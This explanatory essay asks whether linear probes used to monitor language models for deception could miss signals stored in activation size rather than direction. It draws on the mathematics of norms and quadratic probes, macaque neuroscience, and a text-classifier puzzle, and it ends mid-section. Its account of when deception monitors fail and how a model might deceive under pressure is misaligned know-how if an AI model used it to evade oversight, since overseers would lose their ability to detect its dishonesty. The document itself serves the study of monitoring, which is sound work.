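# Activation Magnitude and the Limits of Linear Probes for Detecting Deception

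## What a linear probe reads and what it can miss

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's activations to find out what information the network holds. Researchers have used linear probes on language models to detect grammar, sentiment, whether statements are true and, more recently, signs that a model is being dishonest.

Linear probes are of interest for safety because a model that hides its aims would presumably hide them in what it writes, so reading its output may not be enough. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, give this as the reason to monitor a model's internal state directly. They acknowledge that this assumes a deceiving model forms some coherent, detectable representation of its state and goals, and researchers dispute whether models do.

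Even if that assumption holds, using a linear probe requires another assumption, about the format in which the model represents deception. A linear probe measures how far a model's internal state extends along one learned direction. In brains, the size of a neural response can carry information separate from which neurons respond to what. If the size of a language model's internal state carried a sign of deception, a linear probe might miss it. Part of this question is mathematical and has an exact answer, and the rest depends on how real networks behave. The mathematics is needed first because intuition can both overestimate and underestimate what a linear probe detects.

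### Activations, norms and projections

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. An activation is a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. In Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, each activation has 4,096 numbers.

Most current language models are transformers, and the activation that researchers usually probe in a transformer is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a running sum of the token's initial vector and the output of every layer so far. Each layer applies a linear map to the stream, computes an output from the result and adds that output to the stream, where it stays unless a later layer removes it.

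A vector has a length and a direction. Its length, or norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so (3, 4) has norm 5. Dividing a vector by its norm leaves its direction, here (0.6, 0.8). The vector (6, 8) has the same direction but norm 10. The projection of a vector onto a direction is the signed amount of the vector that lies along that direction. For example, (3, 4) has projection 3 onto (1, 0) and −4 onto (0, −1).

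Transformers also contain a step that deals with length specifically. Because every layer adds to the residual stream, its norm tends to grow with depth. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, ran a million tokens of Wikipedia through seven models and measured this growth, which was extreme in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. A normalisation layer therefore rescales the vector before the next computation. In the version that Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, introduced, called RMSNorm, entry number i of a vector with d entries becomes

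gᵢ · xᵢ / √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d)

where gᵢ is a constant that the model learns. Leave the constants aside and every vector comes out with norm √d, which is 64 for Llama-3-8B. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) come out identical. The older LayerNorm subtracts the average of the entries first and then does the same thing. As Gupta and colleagues point out, nothing later in the step can restore the lost length.

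It matters where a researcher attaches the probe, because the raw residual stream keeps the vector's length while normalisation removes it from the copy that the next layer receives. A feature stored purely in overall length can influence later layers only if a component of fixed size is added to the vector before a normalisation. The direction of the normalised sum then depends on the original vector's length.

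### Training and scoring a probe

A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

If the score exceeds a threshold, the probe flags the input. To find the weights, researchers collect labeled examples of both kinds, run them through the model, record the activations at one layer and fit the weights to predict the labels.

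For honesty, Tyagi and Heimersheim used the MASK benchmark, in which a model is asked a question neutrally, to establish what it believes, and then again under pressure to give a false answer. They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly without pressure, so that a wrong answer counted as dishonesty rather than ignorance. They recorded activations after layer 50 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Because an answer spans many tokens, they had to pool the activations by averaging them over tokens, taking the largest value of each entry, using only the last token, or taking a weighted average.

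Probes are usually fitted with logistic regression, which turns the score into a probability and penalises confident mistakes heavily. The difference-of-means method takes less computation. It averages the activations of each class and uses the difference between the two averages as the weights. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used probes of this kind on true and false statements.

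Researchers commonly report a probe's quality as AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC is convenient because it needs no threshold, but it can overstate how well a probe works at the threshold used in practice. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents under pressure, includes a linear probe for falsification with an AUROC of 0.979. The activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash as it reprocessed transcripts of Gemini agents. The probe caught 56.8% of the positive cases with the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% with it set to flag 1%.

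### A linear probe does read size

A linear probe's score depends on the activation's magnitude as well as its direction, though people sometimes worry that linear probes ignore magnitude. The score includes the projection of the activation onto the probe's weights, so doubling the activation doubles the score, apart from the constant b.

Under the theory behind linear probing, features should vary in size. The linear representation hypothesis says that networks represent features as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form, about all features, from a weak form, about some. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah writes that "linear" should mean that features combine by vector addition and that a more intense instance of a feature is a longer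 step along the same direction. If a model represented a small fib as a short step along a "deception" direction and a large fraud as a long step along the same direction, a linear probe would rank them correctly.

Some probes ignore the size of an activation. Tyagi and Heimersheim also tested a cosine probe, which compares the angle between an activation and the average activation of each class. Multiplying the activation by ten doesn't change the probe's score.

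### Three magnitude codes

A magnitude code represents a feature using the size of an activation, or of part of it, rather than its sign or direction. A linear probe can miss three versions of this code.

A norm code represents a feature by the length of the whole activation vector. For example, honest answers might produce activations of length 10 and deceptive ones activations of length 20, with both groups spread evenly over all directions. No single direction would separate the two groups, because each group's projections onto any direction would be symmetric around zero.

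In an unsigned projection code, deceptive answers lie far from zero on either side along one direction, and honest answers lie close to zero. A linear probe that finds exactly this direction still fails, because it scores the deceptive answers at one end above all the honest ones and those at the other end below them.

The third code is the spread across tokens. For example, one entry of the activation might be 5, 5, 5, 5 over four tokens of an honest answer and 1, 9, 1, 9 over four tokens of a deceptive one. Both sequences average 5, so a probe on the averaged activations cannot distinguish them. Taking the largest value would separate them, so what the probe can detect depends on how the activations are pooled.

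### The equal-means condition

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that no linear predictor can do better than a constant one, which gives every input the same answer, if and only if all classes have the same mean activation. Equivalently, every entry of the activation has zero covariance with the label. The paper's aim was to prevent detection by editing activations so that no linear classifier could recover a chosen concept.

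The proof covers convex training losses, for which the penalty for an average prediction never exceeds the average of the penalties. Logistic regression uses one. A linear probe's average score over a class equals its score at the class mean, so by convexity its average loss on the class is at least the loss at that mean. The probe therefore does no better than it would if every example sat at its class mean. If the classes share a mean, the probe would then give every example the same score, so it can't beat the best constant score. If the means differ, tilting the weights slightly from zero towards the difference lowers the logistic loss below that of the best constant.

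A one-dimensional example shows how a linear probe can miss a difference in magnitude. Class A takes the values −1 and +1 equally often, and class B takes the values −3 and +3 equally often. Both means are 0, so the difference-of-means method has no direction to use. The value +3 is higher than both A values and −3 is lower than both, so B is higher in two of the four possible pairs and the AUROC is 0.5. But the squared values are 1 for every A and 9 for every B, so any threshold between 1 and 9 separates the classes perfectly.

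The condition concerns loss, so a linear rule can still classify or rank better than chance when it holds. In the same example, the rule "call it B if the value exceeds 2" is linear and gets three cases out of four right. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that equal means do not force every linear score to an AUROC of 0.5 either. If one class takes the values −1, −1 and +2 while the other is always 0, both means are 0, but the negated value ranks the first class above the second two times out of three. A logistic probe would not find that ranking because, as the paper adds, a fully fitted one gives a constant score and so an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the data it was fitted to. On new data the means will rarely match exactly, and a little signal can return.

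### What a gain does

A gain is a factor that scales a response up or down without changing its pattern. In the example above, B is A with a gain of 3. If the values are instead 9 and 11, a gain of 1 leaves them unchanged and a gain of 3 makes them 27 and 33. The class means are then 10 and 30, and a threshold at 19 separates the classes without squaring.

The same rule applies to vectors. If activations scatter around a non-zero average vector m, a gain of 3 moves the average to 3m. The difference between the class averages is then 2m, which points along m, and a linear probe can learn that direction. So finding that a network scales up its activations in some condition does not by itself show that a linear probe can't detect the condition.

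How well a linear probe can read a magnitude code depends on how large the mean is relative to the standard deviation. If the unscaled values follow a bell curve and the gain is again 1 or 3, a linear score has an AUROC of almost 1 when the mean is ten standard deviations, about 0.74 when it is one, and about 0.53 when it is a tenth of one. When the mean is zero, the linear score's AUROC is 0.5, while the squared value still gives about 0.80. Real cases can fall anywhere in this range, so researchers have to measure the mean and standard deviation before they can attribute a probe's failure to a magnitude code.

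### Quadratic probes

The obvious remedy is to let the probe square things. A quadratic probe uses products of pairs of entries as well as the entries themselves. Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, write it as

score = xᵀAx + bᵀx + c

where A is a table of weights, one for each pair of entries. Weight 1 on each entry's own square and 0 elsewhere gives the squared norm. Other weights give the squared projection onto any chosen direction. Token spread needs more care, because the squaring has to come before the averaging. In the example above both answers average to 5, and squaring afterwards gives 25 for both. Squaring first gives averages of 25 and 41.

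Quirke and Belrose extended the equal-means condition to quadratic probes, which cannot beat a constant predictor when the classes have the same means and covariances (how the entries vary singly and together). They also edited image datasets so that all classes had equal means and covariances, then trained image classifiers on the result. Two modern designs learned slowly for about 16 passes through the data, after which their loss dropped below what the same designs reached on unedited images. The editing had added information about the classes to more complex statistics, and the networks had learned to use it. This is weak evidence about how language models store their own features, because it concerns image classifiers and information that an editing procedure planted, but it shows that networks can use information that simple probes cannot read.

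A quadratic probe is also harder to train. For an activation vector with 4,096 entries, a linear probe has 4,096 weights and a constant, while a quadratic probe has a weight for each of about 8.4 million distinct products of two entries. Verified examples of deception may be very scarce, and Tyagi and Heimersheim concentrate on training with one to ten. With so few, an unconstrained quadratic probe can fit chance patterns in the sample.

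### Present, readable and used

A quadratic probe may succeed where a linear one fails because the probe itself computes the feature from the activations. Its success therefore doesn't establish that the model encodes the feature nonlinearly.

Suppose one entry of an activation is +1 when a statement is true and −1 when it is false, and another is +1 when the model is about to agree with the statement and −1 when it is about to disagree. The product of the two is −1 exactly when the model is about to give a wrong answer. A quadratic probe can compute that product, so it would appear to detect wrong answers perfectly even if the model never combined the two facts. A linear probe would be at chance. Bigger probes can compute more such combinations, which is why Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) repeats the warning that a complex probe may infer features the network does not use.

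Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed checking a probe by training the same kind of probe on a control task, where the labels are random and only the probe itself can learn them. A probe that does well on random labels has enough capacity to memorise, so its success on real labels is weaker evidence about what the model represents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the resulting measure, selectivity, as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective on part-of-speech tagging than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

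Information is present in an activation if some procedure, however elaborate, could recover it. It is readable by a given kind of probe if that kind can recover it, and the model uses it if later computation depends on it. Presence is a very weak condition. Belrose and colleagues mention that an activation could in principle hold a concept in encrypted form, complete but practically impossible to extract. Readability does not establish use. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that probing measures whether information is available, not its causal role. The residual stream also contains a good deal of information that never shows up in the model's next-token predictions.

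Linear probes can have all of these problems, including reliance on a correlated feature. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe for grammatical category that mostly recognises individual words, many of which nearly always belong to one category. Similarly, a deception probe could rely on a tone or topic that happened to accompany lying in its training data.

Showing that a model uses information requires intervening on the model. Belrose and colleagues removed all linearly readable part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of several language models and measured how much worse the models predicted text. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, whereas removing an equally large random part left it at 0.69, which is good evidence that the model relies on the information. In the smaller model BERT,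 they edited one layer at a time, and the damage was greatest at layer 11. Earlier work had found part of speech easiest to read with a linear probe in earlier layers, so the layer where information is easiest to read need not be the one where the model relies on it most.

A failed probe is harder to interpret than a successful one. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that a probe's failure is poor evidence that the model lacks the information. A linear probe for deception may score near chance for three reasons. The model may encode the information nonlinearly, in which case a quadratic or other suitable probe should succeed on the same data and pass the control-task check. The probe's direction may not transfer from its training data to the new data, in which case a linear probe trained on the new data should succeed. Or the model may lack the information, which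 no finite set of probes can prove.

The first two are easy to confuse. Suppose lies about history push activations to +3 along some direction, lies about chemistry push them to −3, and honest answers stay near 0. When the two topics are pooled, the class means coincide, a linear probe fails, and a quadratic probe succeeds, just as with an unsigned projection code. But a linear probe would work well within either topic. He et al. found a related effect in the embeddings (summary vectors) of four image models. After they equalised the overall class means for an attribute, a linear probe could still read it among images that shared a second label. A quadratic probe's success on pooled data is therefore ambiguous until someone also tries linear probes on each part separately.

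## Response size in the monkey visual cortex

Neuroscientists have studied for decades how a brain response can grow or shrink while its pattern stays the same. Most of the evidence here comes from electrodes that record the spikes (brief electrical pulses) of individual neurons in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys. A neuron's firing rate is its number of spikes per second. The firing rates of many neurons form a vector, like a model's activation, so a population response also has a length and a direction.

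### Tuning and gain

A neuron in the visual system responds strongly to some stimuli and weakly to others. It might fire most to a vertical edge, less to a tilted one and hardly at all to a horizontal one. This preference is the neuron's tuning, and the part of the visual field in which it responds is its receptive field. A gain changes how strongly the neuron responds but not what it prefers. These invented firing rates illustrate the difference for four neurons:

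| Stimulus | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Total | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face, gain 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 18 | 11.4 |
| Face, gain 1 | 20 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 36 | 22.8 |
| Face, gain 1.5 | 30 | 15 | 6 | 3 | 54 | 34.2 |
| House, gain 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 36 | 22.8 |

The three face vectors point in the same direction but differ in length. The house vector is as long as the middle face vector but points in a different direction. If the direction is enough to identify the picture, the length can encode other information.

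Eye position can change the size of a neuron's response without changing which part of the retina the neuron responds to. In *The Influence of the Angle of Gaze upon the Excitability* (Andersen and Mountcastle, 1983), monkeys stared at a small light while a bright square appeared at a fixed distance from it. The light moved between trials, but the square always fell on the same part of the retina, so only the direction of gaze changed. Of 72 neurons in the posterior parietal cortex, 44 had responses that differed significantly with the direction of gaze. For a typical neuron, a 20° shift of gaze changed the response by a factor of 3.8, while the receptive fields stayed fixed to the retina. *Eye position modulates retinotopic responses in early visual areas* cites later work that found such effects as early as V1, the first visual area of the cortex.

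Attention has a similar effect on response size. McAdams and Maunsell (1999), in *Effects of Attention on Orientation-Tuning Functions of Single Neurons*, showed monkeys a striped patch inside a neuron's receptive field and a colored patch outside it. The monkeys had to remember either the angle of the stripes or the color, so the same stripes were relevant on some trials and irrelevant on others. One neuron in area V4, a middle stage of visual processing, had a tuning curve 40 spikes per second high when the monkey ignored the stripes and 57 when it attended to them. Across the 197 V4 neurons with clear tuning, the median increase in height was 26%. Attention did not systematically change the width of the tuning curves, and the preferred angles did not shift.

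A taller curve of the same width is not necessarily a scaled copy of the original, so McAdams and Maunsell plotted the average attended response against the average unattended response at each of 12 angles. Scaling would produce a straight line, and they found one with a slope of 1.32 and a correlation that rounds to 1.00. The line also passed through the neurons' resting activity, which suggests that attention multiplied only the part of the response that the stimulus caused. Pure scaling is an approximation, however, since *Attention and normalization circuits in macaque V1* (2015) found that attention raised the baseline of V1 tuning curves as well as their height, again with little effect on width.

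### Gain as a sign of uncertainty

Wei Ji Ma and colleagues proposed in 2006 that the gain of a population response could represent how certain the brain is about a stimulus. A simple case shows how this could work. Suppose that neurons respond to an object's position, that neuron i prefers position sᵢ, and that all the tuning curves are bell-shaped with the same width σ and evenly spaced. Suppose also that the spike counts rᵢ vary independently and follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. With no prior reason to favor any position, the best estimate is the average of the preferred positions, weighted by the spike counts. The variance around that estimate is

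σ² / (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N)

Doubling every spike count leaves the estimated position unchanged and halves its variance. The pattern of counts across neurons therefore represents the position, and the total count represents the certainty. A linear probe could easily read this certainty by weighting every neuron equally.

Hénaff, Boundy-Singer and colleagues (2020), in *Representation of visual uncertainty through neural gain variability*, propose a different code, in which the signal is how much the gain varies. A neuron's response to one stimulus differs between repetitions, and they model the variance of its spike count as

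λ + σ_G² λ²

where λ is the average count and σ_G is the standard deviation of the gain. The first term is ordinary Poisson noise and the second comes from fluctuations in gain.

They estimated gain variability (σ_G) for neurons in V1 and the next area, V2, from recordings of anesthetized macaques that viewed moving stripes. Lower contrast, or a wider mixture of angles, makes the orientation of the stripes harder to judge. For one neuron, lowering the contrast from 100% to 33% raised σ_G from 0.10 to 0.25. The neuron's Fisher information, a measure of how precisely an ideal decoder could recover the orientation, fell from 7.03 to 2.46. Across neurons, the median correlation between gain variability and orientation uncertainty was 0.49. In V2, where neurons are also tuned to visual texture, gain variability was higher for noise images than for images with a clear texture. V1 neurons, which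 lack that tuning, did not show this difference.

Each neuron's gain changed slowly, so a brief look at a stimulus would yield only one gain value per neuron. To estimate the variability in gain quickly, the brain would have to compare many neurons with the same tuning. Hénaff and colleagues suggest a readout that uses sums, squares and division, which worked well on a simulated population of 250 neurons.

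This is the only code among these findings that a weighted sum could miss. It resembles the spread across tokens, but is measured across neurons. The total response can stay the same while the sum of the squared responses changes. The evidence that the brain reads the code this way is weak, because the decoding was simulated and the monkeys were not performing a task. In the recordings, more uncertain stimuli also tended to produce weaker responses, so a linear readout could still have detected some of the uncertainty.

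### Memorable images evoke larger responses

People tend to agree about which images are easy to remember. This property, called memorability, can differ between two photographs of the same person. Jaegle, Mehrpour and colleagues (2019), in *Population response magnitude variation in inferotemporal cortex predicts image memorability*, tested whether the brain represents memorability by response size. They recorded from inferotemporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of visual processing where the pattern of firing across neurons carries information about which object is in view. They hypothesized that the direction of the IT response vector identifies the image and its length reflects how memorable the image is.

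Two rhesus monkeys saw a long series of images, each exactly twice. They looked at each image for 400 milliseconds and then moved their eyes to one of two targets to report whether it was new or familiar. The second showing came between 4.5 seconds and 4.8 minutes after the first. The memorability scores came from MemNet, a neural network trained on the results of an online memory game with human players. MemNet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.64 with human scores, close to the 0.68 correlation of human scores with one another.

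An electrode session yielded only about 26 units (a unit is a set of spikes that probably come from one neuron). With so few units, the measured size of the population response would depend mostly on which images those neurons happened to prefer. Jaegle and colleagues therefore combined 27 sessions into one artificial population of 707 units. Because the sessions used different images, the researchers matched images across sessions that had similar memorability scores and similar delays between showings. This gave 107 composite images. For each one, they took the norm of the 707 spike counts from 180 to 260 milliseconds after the image appeared.

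The correlation between this norm and memorability was 0.68, and the responses differed in size by about 20% between images. Several other explanations were possible:

- Some patches of IT cortex respond especially strongly to faces and bodies, which might also be memorable. Without the images that contained them, the correlation was 0.62.
- A few very active neurons might have dominated the norm. The correlation remained strong without the highest-firing units.
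- The monkeys' own memory of an image might have changed the response. The correlation was 0.62 for first showings alone and 0.58 for second showings.

It also remained strong in each monkey separately, and when Jaegle and colleagues replaced the norm with the average firing rate.

The scores were predictions about people, but they also predicted which images the monkeys recognized. This makes it more plausible that response size is related to the monkeys' memory, but it does not show that response size affects memory. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between information that a brain response carries and information that later processing uses. Jaegle and colleagues established only that the response carries information about memorability.

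The composite images are another limitation. Each one mixes responses to different pictures with similar scores, which averages out much of what is particular to any one picture, so the correlation for 707 neurons responding to a single picture could be lower. The composites also cannot show identity and memorability in the same set of vectors, so the claim about direction depends on earlier research into how IT cortex represents objects.

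### The same relationship in image classifiers

Jaegle and colleagues then looked for the effect in three convolutional neural networks, a type of network designed for images. HybridCNN sorts pictures into 1,183 kinds of object and scene, while AlexNet and VGG-16 classify objects. Nobody had trained them to remember images or estimate memorability.

They ran 10,000 images with human memorability scores through each network and computed the norm of every hidden layer's output. The correlation between norm and memorability generally increased with depth in all three networks, and at every layer of HybridCNN it was higher than in a copy with random weights. Learning to recognize objects therefore seems to be enough to produce the relationship. The networks lack the brain's feedback connections, so the relationship probably does not depend mainly on attention directed from higher areas.

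The study's finding most relevant to artificial networks is that the size of a network's response came to carry information about memorability, even though the network had no training signal for it. This does not show that the networks used that information, and a safety-relevant property such as deception may behave quite differently.

Recordings from people suggest that response size is only part of how brains represent memorability. Wang, Brunner and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of the spatiotemporal representations of visual, semantic, and memorability features*, recorded from electrodes in 20 neurosurgical patients who viewed 500 images. They took each image's memorability features from a neural network and tested whether images with similar features evoked similar brain responses. The match was above chance in visual areas, memory-related areas and the prefrontal cortex.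 In the ventral temporal cortex, roughly the human counterpart of IT cortex, the recording sites that represented memorability were largely separate from those that represented visual features.

Wang and colleagues got much the same results when they measured similarity by cosine distance, which does not depend on overall scale. If response size alone represented memorability, switching to cosine distance should have changed the results more. But the comparison with the monkey study is loose, because Wang and colleagues used a set of features while Jaegle and colleagues used a single score.

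### A conflict with familiarity

Neurons in IT cortex also fire less when an image is shown a second time, an effect known as repetition suppression. Neuroscientists have proposed that the brain uses this weaker response to recognize familiar images. In *Sharpened Visual Memory Representations Are Reflected in Inferotemporal Cortex*, Jannuzi, Hacker and colleagues (2025) found suppression in most of the visually responsive units they recorded in IT cortex and in the hippocampus, which is important for memory. The suppressed units also carried a signal that matched the monkeys' familiarity judgments.

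This creates a problem, because memorable images raise the response and repetition lowers it. In the data of Jaegle and colleagues, repetition lowered firing by 6.2% on average, while differences between images changed it by up to about 20%. A memorable image can therefore evoke more firing at its second showing than a forgettable image does at its first. If a monkey called an image familiar whenever total firing fell below some threshold, it would often mistake memorable repeats for new images. It would then recognize memorable images worst, although monkeys actually recognize them best.

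In *Resolving a paradox about how vision is transformed into familiarity*, Bohn, Hacker and colleagues (2025) investigated how the brain avoids this mistake. They point out that the brain could compare the second response with the first only if it kept a record of the first, and nobody has explained how it would do that. They gave two monkeys nearly the same task as before and recorded more than 600 units in IT cortex and more than 800 in the hippocampus. They again built composite images, and they measured response size as the average firing rate over all units.

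| | IT cortex | Hippocampus |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of firing with memorability, new images | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Correlation of firing with memorability, repeated images | 0.56 | −0.01 |
| Average drop in firing on repetition | 7.6% | 4.64% |

In the hippocampus, memorability barely affected the overall firing rate, but repetition still lowered it, with a larger drop for more memorable images. A threshold on total hippocampal firing would therefore detect memorable repeats most reliably, as the monkeys did.

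Bohn and colleagues ruled out two simple accounts of how the signal changes between IT cortex and the hippocampus. The correlation with memorability in IT cortex stayed high for the whole half second of viewing, so the hippocampus is not just receiving a late signal from which the effect of memorability has faded. The second account was that hippocampal neurons respond only when IT neurons fire strongly. In a simulation, this rule had to discard 93% of each IT neuron's tuning curve to bring the correlation down to the hippocampal level, which destroyed nearly all the information about familiarity. The recorded hippocampal units had about as much of that information as the IT units did.

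### Separating two signals

A linear readout with unequal weights did fit the data. The invented firing rates below show why this can work. Memorability adds 20 spikes per second to neuron A and 10 to neuron B, while repetition subtracts 10 from both.

| Image | Neuron A | Neuron B | A + B | A − 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgettable, new | 100 | 100 | 200 | −100 |
| Forgettable, repeated | 90 | 90 | 180 | −90 |
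| Memorable, new | 120 | 110 | 230 | −100 |
| Memorable, repeated | 110 | 100 | 210 | −90 |

The plain total fails to separate new images from repeated ones, because a memorable repeat (210) scores above a forgettable new image (200). The weighted sum A − 2B separates them perfectly because it cancels the effect of memorability.

This only works because the two neurons differ in how sensitive they are to memorability. If memorability and repetition only scaled the same pattern of firing, the size of the response couldn't separate them. Suppose memorability multiplied every firing rate by 1.2 and repetition multiplied it by 0.9. A memorable repeat would then produce 1.08 times the basic pattern, and so would a new, slightly memorable image with a gain of 1.08. The two responses would be identical, so no readout could tell them apart.

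To see whether real IT neurons differ enough, Bohn and colleagues defined two directions. The familiarity direction gave every unit the same weight, so it measured total firing. The memorability direction was the average response to the more memorable half of the images minus the average response to the less memorable half, which makes it a difference-of-means probe. The two directions were 51° apart. That angle alone is not strong evidence, because a gain shared by all neurons could also produce an angle. Such a gain moves the response along the average firing pattern, which is at an angle to the equal-weight direction whenever neurons have different average rates.

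The performance of other decoders is better evidence. Bohn and colleagues rotated a decoder through the plane containing the memorability and repetition directions, looking for the angle at which memorability affected its accuracy as it affected the monkeys'. The best match was 95.2° from the memorability direction, so it almost ignored memorability. It still distinguished new from repeated images better than the equal-weight decoder did. If memorability and repetition had only scaled one shared pattern of activity, a decoder at a right angle to memorability could not have distinguished new from repeated images.

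This shows that a linear readout of IT cortex is sufficient, though the brain may not use one. Bohn and colleagues used memorability scores to find the memorability direction, and the brain would have to learn the equivalent from experience. They also chose the best decoder based on how well it fit the monkeys' behavior. Because they recorded the two areas in separate sessions, they could not follow a signal from one to the other.

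The equal-weight decoder shows that one linear probe's failure does not rule out others. The decoder gives misleading answers about familiarity when memorability varies, and a quadratic probe might well have done better. But the decoder failed because of the direction it used, and another linear probe could read the same information.

### Firing rates cannot be negative

Firing rates cannot be negative, so a linear probe can easily compute total response size by adding them up with a weight of 1 for every neuron. If memorable images produce more firing on average than forgettable ones, the mean vectors of the two groups must differ. By the equal-means condition, a linear probe can then do better than a constant guess. The same is true of any gain on a vector whose mean is not zero.

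The norm that Jaegle and colleagues used is not quite the same as the total. For N neurons,

norm² = N × (mean² + variance)

where the mean and variance are taken across the neurons' firing rates. The responses (5, 5) and (10, 0) both total 10, but their norms are about 7.1 and 10, because the second concentrates its firing in one neuron. Suppose that one class always produces (5, 5) and another produces (10, 0) and (0, 10) equally often. Both classes then have the mean (5, 5), so a fitted linear probe would fail even though no firing rate is negative. Gain variability can evade a weighted sum in the same way.

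The correlation with memorability doesn't depend on this difference. It remained strong when Jaegle and colleagues used average firing, and the correlations Bohn and colleagues found in IT cortex were for average firing. Jaegle and colleagues also mention that earlier studies had decoded memorability from patterns of activity in human brain scans, before anyone had shown that response size could account for it.

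Only methods that first remove response size miss it. Jaegle and colleagues give the example of representational similarity analysis, which compares the patterns that different stimuli evoke and typically begins by scaling every response vector to the same length. The nearest equivalent for language models is a cosine probe.

Jaegle and colleagues measured the image classifiers' layers after the nonlinear step, which in these networks replaces negative numbers with zero. As in the brain, the outputs are therefore never negative, and their total is a plain sum.

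Unlike firing rates, the entries of a transformer's residual stream can be negative. For example, (3, 4) and (−3, −4) are both possible activations, with the same norm but sums of 7 and −7. Long activation vectors can therefore cancel out when averaged, as in a norm code, whereas firing rates cannot. The monkey recordings are good evidence that response size can carry content separate from the pattern, but they give little reason to think that a linear readout would miss it.

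## A text classifier that stores two features on one axis

At one layer of a small text classifier, linear probes fail to find information that the classifier later uses. The classifier comes from *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*, a 2026 competition by BlueDot, which teaches courses on AI safety. BlueDot trained a network to predict eight yes/no features of a short text, such as whether it is phrased as a question or mentions a food. It told entrants that seven of the features were linear at a particular layer, and asked them to find the eighth and explain how the network represented it. The eighth feature, "country", was whether the text mentions a country.

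The network starts with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a model that turns a text into 384 numbers and whose weights stayed fixed. Five more layers turn those numbers into eight separate probabilities, one for each feature, so "Is there rice in the soup?" can count as both a question and a mention of food. The puzzle concerns the second of these layers, which produces 64 numbers and then applies a ReLU, replacing every negative number with zero. The network predicts each feature correctly about 95% of the time or more, and each layer receives only the previous layer's output, so those 64 numbers must carry information about all eight features.

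### From a linear probe to a quadratic one

One solver published the solution as a series of tests, starting with the simplest explanations. For each feature, the solver trained two probes on the 64 numbers, one linear and the other a small neural network with one hidden layer. On country, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.487 and the neural network 0.987. On the other seven features, both probes had an AUROC of at least 0.995.

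A flexible probe can succeed by combining two linear features that the model never combined itself. The solver therefore checked whether "country" was a logical combination of two other labels. For each of the 21 pairs among the other seven features, it computed AND (both are true), OR (at least one is true) and XOR (exactly one is true). The best of these 63 combinations matched the country label 51.2% of the time, about as often as guessing would, so a probe could not have built the label from any of these pairs.

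The solver then plotted the activations along their principal components, the directions in which they vary most. Texts that mention a country lay closer to the middle of the cloud than the others. Assigning each text to the class with the nearer average activation was right only 49.5% of the time. This result is better explained by the two classes having almost the same center than by the solver's conclusion that the country texts had no common center. Choosing the nearer of two averages is a linear rule, so it fails for the same reason as the linear probe.

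If country texts lie closer to the middle, the length (norm) of the whole vector might separate the classes. Scoring each text by its norm gave an AUROC of 0.21, so country texts usually had shorter vectors. Reversing the score gives 0.79, well above chance but far below the neural network's 0.987. The norm includes variation from the other seven features and measures distance from zero rather than from the middle of the cloud.

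Numbers that have passed through a ReLU can't be negative, like the firing rates in the monkey recordings. This constraint doesn't help a linear probe here, because the classes have nearly the same average activations but differ in the length of their activation vectors.

The solver next tried a quadratic probe on only the first eight principal components, which give 36 products of two entries instead of the 2,080 that 64 numbers would give. The AUROC rose to 0.973. It was 0.86 with two components and 0.99 with about twelve, so the code occupies only a small part of the 64-dimensional space.

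### Reading the shape from eigenvalues

A quadratic probe's weights also describe the shape of the boundary between the classes. The part of its score that comes from products is xᵀAx, where A is the table of weights. If A is symmetric, there are perpendicular directions q₁, q₂ and so on, called eigenvectors, for which

xᵀAx = λ₁(q₁ᵀx)² + λ₂(q₂ᵀx)² + … + λ₈(q₈ᵀx)²

Each qᵢᵀx is the projection of the activation onto one direction, and the eigenvalue λᵢ is the weight on its square. All the products of different entries have disappeared, which makes the shape easier to see:

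- If all the eigenvalues have the same sign, the boundary is a closed surface like a stretched ball, with one class inside.
- If the signs are mixed, the boundary is open, like a saddle.
- If one eigenvalue is much larger than the rest, the boundary is close to two parallel walls, with one class between them and the other on both outer sides.

The solver's eigenvalues were −8.47, −2.58, −0.93, −0.83, −0.52, −0.46, −0.07 and 0.70. The first is more than three times the second in magnitude, so the boundary is roughly two parallel planes. Because the first eigenvalue is negative, the score for "country" falls as an activation moves away from zero along q₁ in either direction. A projection of 1 or −1 onto q₁ contributes −8.47 to the score, and a projection of 2 or −2 contributes −33.88.

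A direction with a large eigenvalue adds little to the score if the activations hardly vary along it, so the eigenvalues alone don't show how much q₁ contributes. The solver also tested q₁ by itself, and it gave an AUROC of 0.944, compared with 0.972 for all eight directions together.

### Food from the sign, country from the distance

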